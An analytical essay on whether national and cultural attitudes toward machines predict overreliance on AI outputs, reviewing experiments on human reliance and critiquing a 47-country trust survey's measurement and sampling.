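# Do Cultural Attitudes Toward Machines Predict Miscalibrated Trust in AI Systems?

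## How an attitude could lead to misplaced trust, and how to measure it

Research on trust in automation studies how much people are willing to depend on machines, and whether that much dependence is warranted. It began with autopilots and industrial control rooms, and now covers AI systems that suggest diagnoses, label documents and answer questions. One branch compares countries. In surveys, people in some countries speak much more warmly of robots and AI than people in others, which raises the worry that a population that likes machines more will check them less and follow more of their errors.

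The worry matters for human oversight, which is a person's duty and practical ability to check, override or stop an AI system. If the worry is correct, the same oversight rule could protect people well in one country and badly in another. But the worry combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- *Country to attitude.* Populations differ in their attitude toward machines, which is what people say, in answer to a questionnaire, about robots, automation or AI in general. Testing this takes comparable samples, and some assurance that the questions work the same way everywhere and that the gap doesn't just reflect national habits of agreeing or of picking extreme answers.
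- *Attitude to reliance.* People with the warmer attitude act on a machine's output more often. Testing this takes answers and conduct from the same people, preferably with the questionnaire well before the task.
- *Reliance to error.* The extra reliance lands on wrong outputs and does harm. Testing this takes a task in which the researchers know when the machine was wrong.

Few studies cover all three links. An opinion survey covers only the link from country to attitude, while a laboratory task with American volunteers can cover the other two but doesn't compare countries. Combining findings from separate studies is sound only if the people, questions and machines in them are reasonably alike.

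### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system that might fail. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes it as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does. Researchers measure trust by asking people questions. Reliance is acting on the system's output, and researchers measure it by recording what people do.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists several papers that confuse trust with reliance by treating one as a measure of the other. Papers also use different terms. Patton calls the behavior "dependence" and reserves "reliance" for agreeing with an alarm that stays silent. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), on AI support for industrial decisions, reports "intended reliance", which is what participants said they would do in later tasks.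 Intended reliance is a form of trust, because participants have not yet acted on it.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is following output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Each has a rate (the upright bar means "given that the output was"):

P(follow | wrong) = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

P(reject | right) = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

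In a 2026 paper on what they call cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had rigged to randomly give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one. This group consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones.

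The 79.8% rate at which people followed the chatbot's wrong answers overstates the harm, because some of those people would have made the same mistake alone. Participants with no chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants who had one got 31.5% right on the puzzles where it was faulty, including those where they didn't consult it. The faulty answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is still a serious drop.

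Researchers disagree about how to handle this overlap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person had thought beforehand. Another ten recorded the person's own answer before showing the advice and looked only at cases where the two differed. They measured how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The remaining two classified outcomes by whether the machine's influence had helped or hurt.

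The choice of measure matters when comparing countries. If participants in one country are less practised at the task, they will make more of the same mistakes as the machine on their own, and the simpler measure will make them look more overreliant even if the machine never changed anyone's mind.

Trust can also be misplaced through under-scrutiny, which is checking output less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. Suppose a machine errs with frequency *e*, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and a check takes effort *c*, measured in the same units as *L*. If a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. For example, if a check takes two minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile when the machine errs more than once in thirty outputs. Someone who never checks a machine that errs once in ten is under-scrutinising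 it, even on a day when every output is right. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency behind this, which is letting a machine's output replace one's own search and checking. An example would be a driver who stops watching the road in a car that drives itself under supervision.

Miscalibrated trust covers all of these mismatches, too little as well as too much.

### Why the more overreliant group can decide better

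A person may follow many of a machine's wrong outputs because they are generally ready to follow whatever it produces, or because they have trouble telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. The policy worry is mostly about general readiness, but whether that readiness does harm depends on the machine.

Take a task with two options, so that rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. Group A follows 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. Group B follows 80% and 40%. If the system is right with frequency *p*, a group's accuracy is

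*p* × P(follow | right) + (1 − *p*) × P(reject | wrong)

which gives these scores:

| System is right | Group A | Group B | Someone who follows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 89.5% | 78% | 90% |
| 57% of the time | 71% | 71% | 57% |
| 50% of the time | 67.5% | 70% | 50% |

Group A is more overreliant than group B in every row, but it makes far better decisions when the system is good. It follows 15 points more of the right outputs and 20 points more of the wrong ones, so it makes better decisions overall when the ratio of right to wrong outputs is above 20 to 15, or an accuracy of about 57%. This comparison treats every mistake as equally serious. With the 90% system, group B's caution leads to better results only if following a wrong output does more than 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is much more plausible for a missed tumour than for a mislabelled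 photograph.

The two groups are about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The gap between the share of right outputs and the share of wrong outputs that they follow is 35 points for A and 40 for B. The usual index from signal detection theory, which adjusts for floor and ceiling effects, instead puts A slightly ahead, 1.4 to 1.1. The groups differ in how readily they follow outputs, whether right or wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation and compares people's results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task. It then divides the shortfall into a part due to following too much or too little and a part due to failing to tell the cases apart.

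Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern in real people. They had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Those who saw the fuller display followed 77.4% of right advice, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict, and overrode 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. They followed the AI more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong, though the sample was too small to confirm the change on wrong advice across all the displays. Their accuracy was still higher, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%, but below the 75% they would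 have scored by following every recommendation.

There is therefore no single correct rate of following. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three tests that researchers have used for excessive following, and they give different results. The first compares overall acceptance with the system's accuracy. With the 90% system, group A accepts 91.5% of outputs and just fails, while group B accepts 76% and passes; with the 50% system, both fail. Under the second test, people fail if they accept wrong outputs more often than right ones, and both groups pass easily. The third and strictest test compares how often people abandon a right answer after wrong advice with how often they abandon a wrong answer after right advice. It requires each person's own prior answer, which many experiments never collect.

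### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Researchers have long studied whether attitudes predict reliance, with mostly discouraging results. Patton gathered correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they then depended on it. The average was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that level, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence between people. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes come from very small groups (the 0.71 from six people), so the true spread is probably narrower. Patton and Wickens (2024) reached the same conclusion in a published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They added that when experimenters make a machine more reliable, people's trust ratings rise about twice as fast as their dependence on it.

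The relation may be a little stronger for checking. Patton found an average correlation of −0.14 between trust and monitoring, which became −0.31 after Patton excluded one study where checking meant clicking to reveal more information rather than just glancing over. The larger figure rests on two studies, one with 35 people and one with six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* combines three further experiments and also reports that people who trust automation more spend less time looking at it. The direction seems right and fits the worry about under-scrutiny, but the size of the relation is very uncertain.

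Some recent AI experiments report much larger numbers. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated assistant. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust in the assistant. In cases where their first opinion differed from the assistant's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Across this task and two rounds of science questions with laypeople, the correlations between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95.

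Those correlations are not comparable with Patton's 0.15. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes nearly all the variation between individuals. Their ratings also measure how people felt about one assistant minutes after learning whether it had just been right. A country survey measures something closer to a lasting disposition, and Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier work in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

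Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment gives the worry more support. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another; about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Someone who had just accepted several wrong answers without noticing would have good reason to report that the chatbot seemed trustworthy, so accepting the answers may have partly caused the higher trust.

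Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided that problem. They surveyed a sample of US residents about AI and automation, waited a week, and then invited the same people to do what looked like an unrelated job, checking greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Of the 2,784 people who did the job, 1,230 had answered the survey. Those with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitude predicted performance better than any demographic trait. The sceptics caught more errors but also changed more figures that were already right.

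This is the best evidence that a general attitude, measured beforehand, goes with overreliance. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because only 39% of the people surveyed came back for the task and all of them lived in one country. The "AI" was also right only 43% of the time, since four of the seven figures that counted toward the score were wrong. That is well below the 57% at which the ranking of groups A and B reverses, so distrusting the "AI" improved accuracy almost automatically. Beck and colleagues' finding that favourable people miss more errors could well carry over to a system that is right 95% of the time, but their finding that sceptics are more accurate might not. The chatbot puzzles give sceptics the same advantage, because about half the answers were wrong.

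### How a gap shrinks along the chain

Even if every link holds, the effect gets smaller at each step. Suppose two countries differ by half a standard deviation in attitude toward machines, a sizeable gap for a survey. Suppose also that attitude and reliance correlate at 0.2, a bit above Patton's average. The gap in reliance that attitude can account for is then

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations

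If individual overreliance rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a made-up but not unreasonable figure, the two countries would differ by 2.5 points. For example, people in one country might follow 40% of wrong outputs on average, and people in the other 42.5%. A study would need around 1,570 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The average experiment in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 people in total.

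The calculation assumes that attitude is the only thing connecting country with reliance. Countries also differ in schooling, familiarity with the task, and how much trouble employees get into for overruling a system, and any of these could add to the gap or cancel it. By the same calculation, if an experiment finds a national difference in reliance of half a standard deviation, attitude is probably not the main reason.

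### Links between persons and links between countries

Patton's correlations and Beck and colleagues' results describe differences between people, but the worry is about differences between countries. A relation that holds among people can disappear or even reverse among countries, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each cell gives an attitude score from 1 to 7, then the share of wrong outputs that people with that attitude follow.

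| | Coolest third | Middle third | Warmest third | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 2, 50% | 3, 55% | 4, 60% | 3, 55% |
| Country Y | 3, 40% | 4, 45% | 5, 50% | 4, 45% |
| Country Z | 4, 30% | 5, 35% | 6, 40% | 5, 35% |

Within each country, overreliance is 5 points higher for each additional point of attitude, but across the countries, average overreliance is 10 points lower for each additional point of average attitude. Both figures are correct. Perhaps people in country Z work with machines every day, and the experience has made them both fonder of machines and quicker to spot a bad output. A regulator who read only the individual-level research would worry most about Z, even though people there follow the fewest incorrect outputs.

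Something like this may have happened in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking. It reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust in the system and agreement with its advice across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three display versions it compares (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). A reversal that large would require big differences between the versions in both trust and agreement. Without an account of those differences, it's safer not to rely on either the overall correlation or the ones within versions.

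Recruiting more participants in each country makes the country averages more precise, but it doesn't add data points on why countries differ. A study with 120 people in each of three countries has 360 data points on how people differ and only three on why countries do. Even if attitude had no effect, three countries would line up in the predicted order one time in six. A correlation across three points has to exceed 0.997 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

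### What researchers mean by culture

Studies in this field that offer a cultural explanation, rather than only comparing countries, mostly draw on two bodies of theory. The older one comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on several value dimensions using surveys of IBM employees from 1967 to 1973. Three of the dimensions recur in work on automation. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal. Individualism is how loosely people's lives are tied to those of their group. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by unknown situations. It is easy to derive predictions from these dimensions. People used to deferring to superiors might defer to a machine, especially one their boss installed. People who dislike uncertainty might welcome a machine that reduces it, or might distrust the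 machine because it is unfamiliar.

The other theory sorts societies by where a person's worth comes from and how trust gets started. In dignity cultures, which researchers place in North America and Western Europe, people tend to trust strangers until given a reason not to. In face cultures, common in East Asia, a person's worth depends on how others see them, and trust is high inside the group and low outside it. In honor cultures, which researchers locate around the Mediterranean and in the Middle East, Latin America and the southern United States, people start out with little trust in one another or in institutions. The theory describes trust between people, so its predictions about AI depend on a further assumption about whether a machine counts as a stranger, a group member or an institution.

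Researchers often infer culture from nationality, which Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016) show is a rough proxy in *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five Personality Traits*. They surveyed 120 students at one university each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They inferred whether a student's culture was a dignity, face or honor culture from the country, but measured Hofstede's values individually, and the results conflicted with his published national scores. The American students scored highest of the three groups on uncertainty avoidance, although the United States has the lowest national score. The Turkish students scored lowest on power distance, although Turkey has the highest national score. Values may have changed in the forty-odd years since Hofstede surveyed IBM staff, students may differ from those staff, or the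 scale may work differently in translation.

The relationship between cultural values and trust in automation also varied by country. Uncertainty avoidance correlated with higher general trust among the American students (0.30) and the Turkish students (0.20), but had no visible relation to trust among the Taiwanese students. Power distance was related to trust only in Turkey. The effects of dignity, face and honor cultures are even harder to test, because the sample has only one country of each type. Any difference between Turkey, an honor culture, and America, a dignity culture, could equally reflect differences between the two universities, languages or economies.

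## The 47-country survey: how much of the trust gap is real

The broadest evidence on how attitudes differ by country comes from an online survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide the countries into 17 emerging and 30 advanced economies. In the emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in the advanced ones.

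The 18-point gap is large. If willingness to trust follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the gap equals about 0.46 standard deviations, close to the half a standard deviation used in the earlier calculation of how a gap in attitudes produces a smaller gap in behavior. That calculation assumed that people's attitudes really differed by that much. Some of the difference could instead come from how the questions work in different languages, from answering habits, or from who joins online survey panels.

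### The questions and the countries

Respondents read a short definition of AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each to one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. Seven items measured trust, not actual reliance, by asking how willing respondents were to rely on such a system's output, share personal information with it, and trust it. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and anyone at "somewhat willing" or above counts toward the 57% and the 39%.

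Nigeria came first, with 79% willing to trust AI, followed by India (76%), Egypt (71%) and China (68%). Finland came last with 25%, and Japan was 46th of 47 with 28%. Japan's rank depends heavily on the question. It came 33rd when the researchers asked whether AI systems are accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound, which people can believe without being willing to depend on them. Advanced and emerging economies also overlap. Majorities in Norway and Spain, both advanced, were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% in Poland, which is emerging.

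Six countries account for much of the trust gap between emerging and advanced economies. On the seven-point scale, with each country weighted equally, the emerging economies average about 4.5 and the advanced ones 3.8, a difference of 0.64 before rounding. The six are Nigeria, India, China, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which together average almost 5. Without them, the other eleven emerging economies average 4.2 and the difference falls to 0.36.

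### Whether the questions work the same way everywhere

Comparing national averages makes sense only if people with the same attitude give the same answer wherever they live. Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. To test it, researchers treat each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what researchers want to know but can't observe directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer they would expect from someone whose attitude is at an agreed zero point, and the error is the part of the answer specific to that person and that question. Researchers estimate these quantities from how answers to several questions vary together, then check at three levels how many of them can be equal across countries.

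- *Configural invariance* means that the same questions belong together in every country, so the countries at least share the concept.
- *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are equal as well. Researchers can then compare relations, such as whether trust rises with income as steeply in Korea as in Chile.
- *Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are also equal. Comparing averages, as the 57% and 39% do, requires this level.

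Suppose that people in two countries trust AI equally, with an average attitude of 0 in both, and that the loading is 1 in both. In the first country the intercept is 4.0. In the second it is 4.6, because the translator chose a word for "willing" that is closer to "prepared to". The average answers are then

4.0 + 1 × 0 = 4.0 in the first country

4.6 + 1 × 0 = 4.6 in the second

The second country appears 0.6 points more trusting, almost the whole difference between emerging and advanced economies, although its people are no more trusting. The shift has to affect most of the questions to produce a gap this large. If it affected only one of the seven, the average would move by less than 0.1.

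Shifted intercepts do occur in practice. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* compares domestic and international students at a Chinese university, using a fit index on which 1 is perfect and a drop of more than 0.01 usually counts as failure. The index was 0.956 when only the structure was the same for both groups, 0.954 with equal loadings, and 0.943 with equal intercepts. Most of the last drop came from one question, which asked whether students worried about finding a satisfactory job after graduation and didn't mention AI. Students in the two groups with the same underlying level of anxiety answered it differently. Letting its intercept differ between the groups raised the index to 0.953.

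A translated item can also load too weakly to be useful. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) translated a British-developed scale of attitudes toward AI into Japanese and gave it to 3,689 people. They dropped the item "Organizations use AI unethically" because its standardized loading was only 0.17, which meant it barely measured the attitude. They suspect that Japanese respondents took it as a question more about institutions than about AI.

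Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate each questionnaire and a different set of professionals translate it back into English. They report that the items within each measure are consistent with one another, and that a statistical model of what drives trust fits the data well (0.94 on the same index). But they fitted that model to all the countries pooled together, with one set of intercepts, so its good fit can't show whether separate countries would need different ones. Their methods appendix contains no test of invariance, and the 18-point gap depends on the assumption that scalar invariance holds.

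Results from similar questionnaires make that assumption doubtful. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a scale of trust in generative AI with large samples in China and the United States. They found equal structure and loadings across the two countries, but only partly equal intercepts. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. Their one-factor scale showed metric invariance but not scalar invariance.

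A survey on another subject shows more clearly how much this matters for rankings. In *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalyzed a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions rated scientists. Scalar invariance failed, so they used a technique called alignment, which estimates each country's average while allowing some intercepts and loadings to differ. Ranks changed for 62 of the 68. Most moved only a little, but Uruguay fell 15 places, South Korea fell 11, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose 12. Alignment worked for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness in the original scale, so some countries may have moved because Yang and Ma were measuring something narrower. If the same is true of the AI survey, the order of countries next to each other in its table means little, but the gap between Nigeria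 and Finland is much more reliable.

Even a successful test could not rule out that every intercept in a country is too high in proportion to its loading. That would produce the same answers as a warmer attitude, and no analysis of those items alone can distinguish the two. A national habit of giving high answers to every question would cause this shift, and detecting it requires questions on which a high answer is unfavorable to AI.

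### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on the question. Yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements or choosing the upper end of a scale, is the response style most likely to inflate trust. A tendency to choose extreme answers matters less, because "somewhat willing" and "completely willing" count equally toward the 57% and 39% figures. If yes-saying explains the gap, people in emerging economies should also report more worry about AI and more concern about its risks.

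In emerging economies, 56% of respondents felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 64% in advanced economies. Concern about a list of 13 risks was practically equal, at 78% and 79%. Yes-saying, the tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of their content, can't alone explain this pattern, because it would have raised worry and concern in emerging economies along with trust.

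It could still account for part of the gap. Suppose that a warmer attitude raises the share giving a favorable answer and lowers the share giving an unfavorable one by the same amount *d*, while yes-saying raises both by *y*. For trust and concern about risks,

*d* + *y* = 57 − 39 = 18

−*d* + *y* = 78 − 79 = −1

which gives *d* = 9.5 and *y* = 8.5. On these assumptions yes-saying is responsible for almost half the gap. Optimism and worry make a better-matched pair, since respondents rated both as emotions on the same five-point scale. Optimism was 21 points higher in emerging economies (82% against 61%) and worry 8 points lower, so *d* is 14.5 and *y* is 6.5, and about two thirds of the difference in optimism survives.

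Both calculations probably overestimate the effect of yes-saying, because they treat concern as the opposite of trust. People can want to use a tool and also fear what it will do to society. In Gillespie and colleagues' model, concern about risks was barely related to trust once they accounted for expected benefits, AI literacy and confidence in institutions. If trust and concern are largely separate, equal concern in the two groups suggests there is little yes-saying to correct for.

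One question avoids the problem because its scale runs from a favorable answer to an unfavorable one. Respondents said whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or the risks outweigh the benefits. Half the people in emerging economies put the benefits ahead, compared with 38% in advanced economies. The question doesn't measure trust, but the 12-point gap fits the estimate from optimism and worry, with about two thirds of the trust gap remaining.

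Other answers in the survey also suggest yes-saying. In the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, majorities agreed that AI regulation is needed, and majorities also agreed that there is too much of it. A person can consistently hold both views, for instance by wanting fewer but better rules, but it's unlikely that so many do. But India and the United Arab Emirates had the two lowest shares agreeing that regulation is needed (48% and 57%), the opposite of what a general habit of agreeing would produce.

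The country averages also suggest yes-saying in countries that contribute little to the trust gap. People in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico rated both the benefits and the risks of AI highly, at around 3.9 and 3.7 out of 5, but their trust, at 4.0 to 4.2 out of 7, is only slightly above the average for advanced economies. The six most enthusiastic emerging economies, which contribute most to the gap, combine high trust with rather low concern (3.1 to 3.4), so yes-saying is least able to explain their high trust.

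Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people supported it more. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. The result may also be a trace of the same habit among individuals, since people who choose high answers throughout would produce the same correlation.

Gillespie and colleagues removed respondents who answered implausibly fast, failed two attention checks, or failed one and also gave the same answer to item after item. This removes careless respondents, but not attentive ones who tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

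The reference-group effect is a separate problem. People often rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so a tall man in a tall country may call himself average. For trust, this would make the measured gap too small. A Nigerian surrounded by enthusiasts might describe a fairly trusting attitude as neutral, while a Finn with the same attitude would consider it enthusiastic.

Self-rated skill is more exposed to such distortions, because people can overestimate their ability. In emerging economies 74% said they could use AI effectively, compared with 51% in advanced ones, a gap of 23 points. The gap was only 9 points (70% against 61%) on the survey's one factual test, which asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. That test is also imperfect, because the right answer is "yes" for all three technologies, so people who tend to answer "yes" to any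 question can get full marks without knowing anything about AI.

### Who joins an online panel

Gillespie and colleagues recruited respondents from a commercial company's survey panels. They matched each national sample to official statistics on age, sex and region, mostly to within 5 percentage points. The appendix lists the exceptions. People over 65 were underrepresented in eight countries (10% of the Chinese sample against a target of 17%, for example), and respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than their countries' populations.

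The larger problem is that samples in emerging economies tended to contain too many graduates, while those in most advanced economies roughly matched the population. Graduates made up 87% of the sample in India, 82% in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, 78% in Nigeria, 76% in China and 74% in Saudi Arabia. These six countries also account for over two fifths of the trust gap. In the other eleven emerging economies, graduates averaged 47% of the sample, the same as in the advanced economies, and the trust gap was smaller, at 0.36 points.

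Education matters because graduates trust AI more. Across the whole survey, 52% of people with a university education were willing to trust it, compared with 39% of people without. In the 17 emerging economies together, 59% of respondents were graduates. If the true share were 20%, an assumption for the sake of illustration, then restoring it would lower measured trust by

(0.59 − 0.20) × (52 − 39) ≈ 5 points

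and leave a gap of about 13. Gillespie and colleagues made their own adjustment for age and education, and found that the differences between countries and between the two economic groups remained statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Neither adjustment deals with people who would never join an online panel. A farmer without a degree who takes internet surveys may be quite unlike a neighbor who doesn't, and giving the first one more weight won't reveal what the second one thinks. It is possible to work out what those missing people would have to be like to close the gap. If panel members resemble only half the adults in emerging economies, the other half would need an average trust of 21%, lower than in any country surveyed:

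0.5 × 57 + 0.5 × 21 = 39

If panel members resemble more than about 68% of adults, the gap couldn't close even if nobody else trusted AI at all.

The figures on use look much less reliable. In emerging economies, 80% of respondents said they intentionally used AI at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies. The figure was 92% in India and Nigeria, which can't be the rate for all adults because a substantial share of adults there are not online. Correcting for the proportion of graduates, as with trust, would take roughly 7 points off the 22-point gap in use but would still leave out the offline population. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption figures are self-reported. AI providers' counts of active accounts would be a better test, provided that analysts divide them by the whole adult population and allow for countries where a provider doesn't operate.

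The shortage of rural and less educated respondents matters less for studying human oversight than for describing a nation. People who check an AI's diagnoses or hiring recommendations for work are mostly educated and have internet access, so they resemble the survey panel more than they resemble the general population.

### Income, AI literacy and political regime

A trust gap can be real without having a cultural cause. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) offers an economic explanation, which is that people in countries with fewer resources, such as doctors, have more to gain from AI and so more reason to trust it. The survey results fit this explanation, since 82% of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. But people who already like AI may also notice its benefits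 more readily.

Among individuals, 69% of those who placed themselves in a high income group trusted AI, compared with 32% of those in a low one, but the richer group of countries is less trusting than the poorer group. This is the same reversal as in the invented table of countries X, Y and Z, but in real data. We therefore can't use the higher trust among wealthy individuals to predict how a country's attitude will change as it grows richer.

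Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tested a political explanation by comparing the same survey's 47 national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. With democracy as the only predictor, each additional point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust on the seven-point scale. Emerging economies scored higher than advanced ones on trust, acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, and controlling for the democracy index shrank these gaps by 35 to 40%.

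They give several possible reasons. People who live with opaque decisions by the state may come to expect less explanation from machines. People brought up to defer to authority may also defer to a system that authorities endorse, and people who defend their country's institutions may become more tolerant of opacity in general. Some respondents in authoritarian states may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, in which case differences associated with the democracy index would partly reflect caution in answering as well as attitude.

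The relation persists without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so it isn't due only to a few autocracies. It also persists with democracy scores from 2017, before the current boom in AI. For trust, however, the coefficient falls from 0.18 to 0.09 when Kiss and Rosa-García control for GDP per head and the sample's sex, age and education. It falls to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, when they also control for three measures of AI literacy. The relation stays significant for accepting AI and for seeing it as trustworthy. With all these controls, being an emerging economy also makes little or no difference.

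Two features of the analysis make it doubtful that literacy and demography explain the gap away. The full model estimates the effects of 11 characteristics, many of them correlated, from only 47 countries. The literacy measures are also self-reported, based on how much respondents say they know about AI, how well they say they use it and whether they say they have had training. People who tend to choose favorable answers will score high on both literacy and trust, so adjusting for literacy may remove the effect of that tendency on trust, along with any true effect of knowledge. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* also reports that, in a survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries, the relation between people's confidence in using AI and their trust in it varied from country to country, which is another reason for caution.

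Culture in the narrower sense has had only a limited test. When Kiss and Rosa-García added an index of individualism and collectivism, the relation between democracy and the acceptance and perceived trustworthiness of AI hardly changed. But the index doesn't cover all 47 countries, and the missing ones aren't a random sample. Neither Kiss and Rosa-García nor Gillespie and colleagues tested economic growth, which could matter separately from wealth.

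Confidence in institutions may be the best clue to what the gap consists of. In Gillespie and colleagues' model, people who were one standard deviation higher in confidence that laws, companies and public bodies would keep AI safe were 0.62 standard deviations higher in trust. The corresponding figure for AI literacy was 0.11. In emerging economies, 84% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64% in advanced economies, and 55% thought current safeguards were adequate, compared with 37%. The figure of 0.62 is probably too high, because one item used to measure this confidence was whether safeguards made respondents feel comfortable with the use of AI, which is close to measuring trust itself. Still, much of the trust in AI that the survey measured seems to be trust in whoever builds and regulates it. Someone with this kind of trust might happily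 use an approved system and yet read each of its outputs as carefully as a skeptic would.

### Why agreement between surveys proves less than it seems to

Other surveys have mostly found the same pattern. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *Trust in AI*, report that trust was lower in advanced economies in the same research program's earlier survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries. Gillespie and colleagues also cite a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos in which AI use and positive attitudes were particularly high in emerging economies. The agreement is weaker on trust itself. Kiss and Rosa-García describe a study of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which people in flawed democracies had a more positive overall attitude toward AI than people in full democracies, but the two groups did not differ on a question about trust in AI solutions.

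The later survey included all 17 countries from the earlier one, with new respondents. The four emerging economies among them scored 1.06 points higher than the thirteen advanced ones on willingness to rely on AI in 2022 and 1.04 points higher in 2024, so the gap is evidently not a fluke of who responded in one year. It is larger than the 0.64-point gap in trust across all 47 countries, partly because India and China make up half of this emerging group.

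A stable gap can nevertheless have a stable cause that has nothing to do with attitude. Suppose that each country's score in a survey is the sum of its true attitude, its habits of answering and some noise, and that across countries these are unrelated and have variances of 4, 4 and 1. The scores from two such surveys will correlate at

(4 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4 + 1) = 0.89

which looks like excellent confirmation, although attitude accounts for only half of what they share. Further surveys of the same kind would average out the noise and leave the answering habits untouched. Online panels, translated questions and self-rating scales are common to many of these polls, so any bias that comes with them is likely to be common too.

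Changes within a country are easier to trust than differences between countries. Over two years, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. How people tend to answer surveys and how the questions are translated change little in that time, so they can't readily explain these declines. The survey is therefore measuring something about people's views of AI, even if it measures the gap between Japan and Brazil less reliably.

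### How much of the gap survives

| Test | How much of the 18-point gap remains |
|---|---|
| Unequal intercepts | Unknown, because Gillespie and colleagues report no test |
| Yes-saying | Between about half and all of it; two thirds by the better-matched comparisons |
| Too many graduates in emerging economies | About 13 points, if the true share of graduates is 20% |
| People outside online panels | Unknown, but the gap can't vanish if panel members resemble more than 68% of adults |
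| Leaving out the six most enthusiastic emerging economies | Just over half, measured on the seven-point scale |
| Political regime | 60 to 65%, though this explains the gap and doesn't make it less real |

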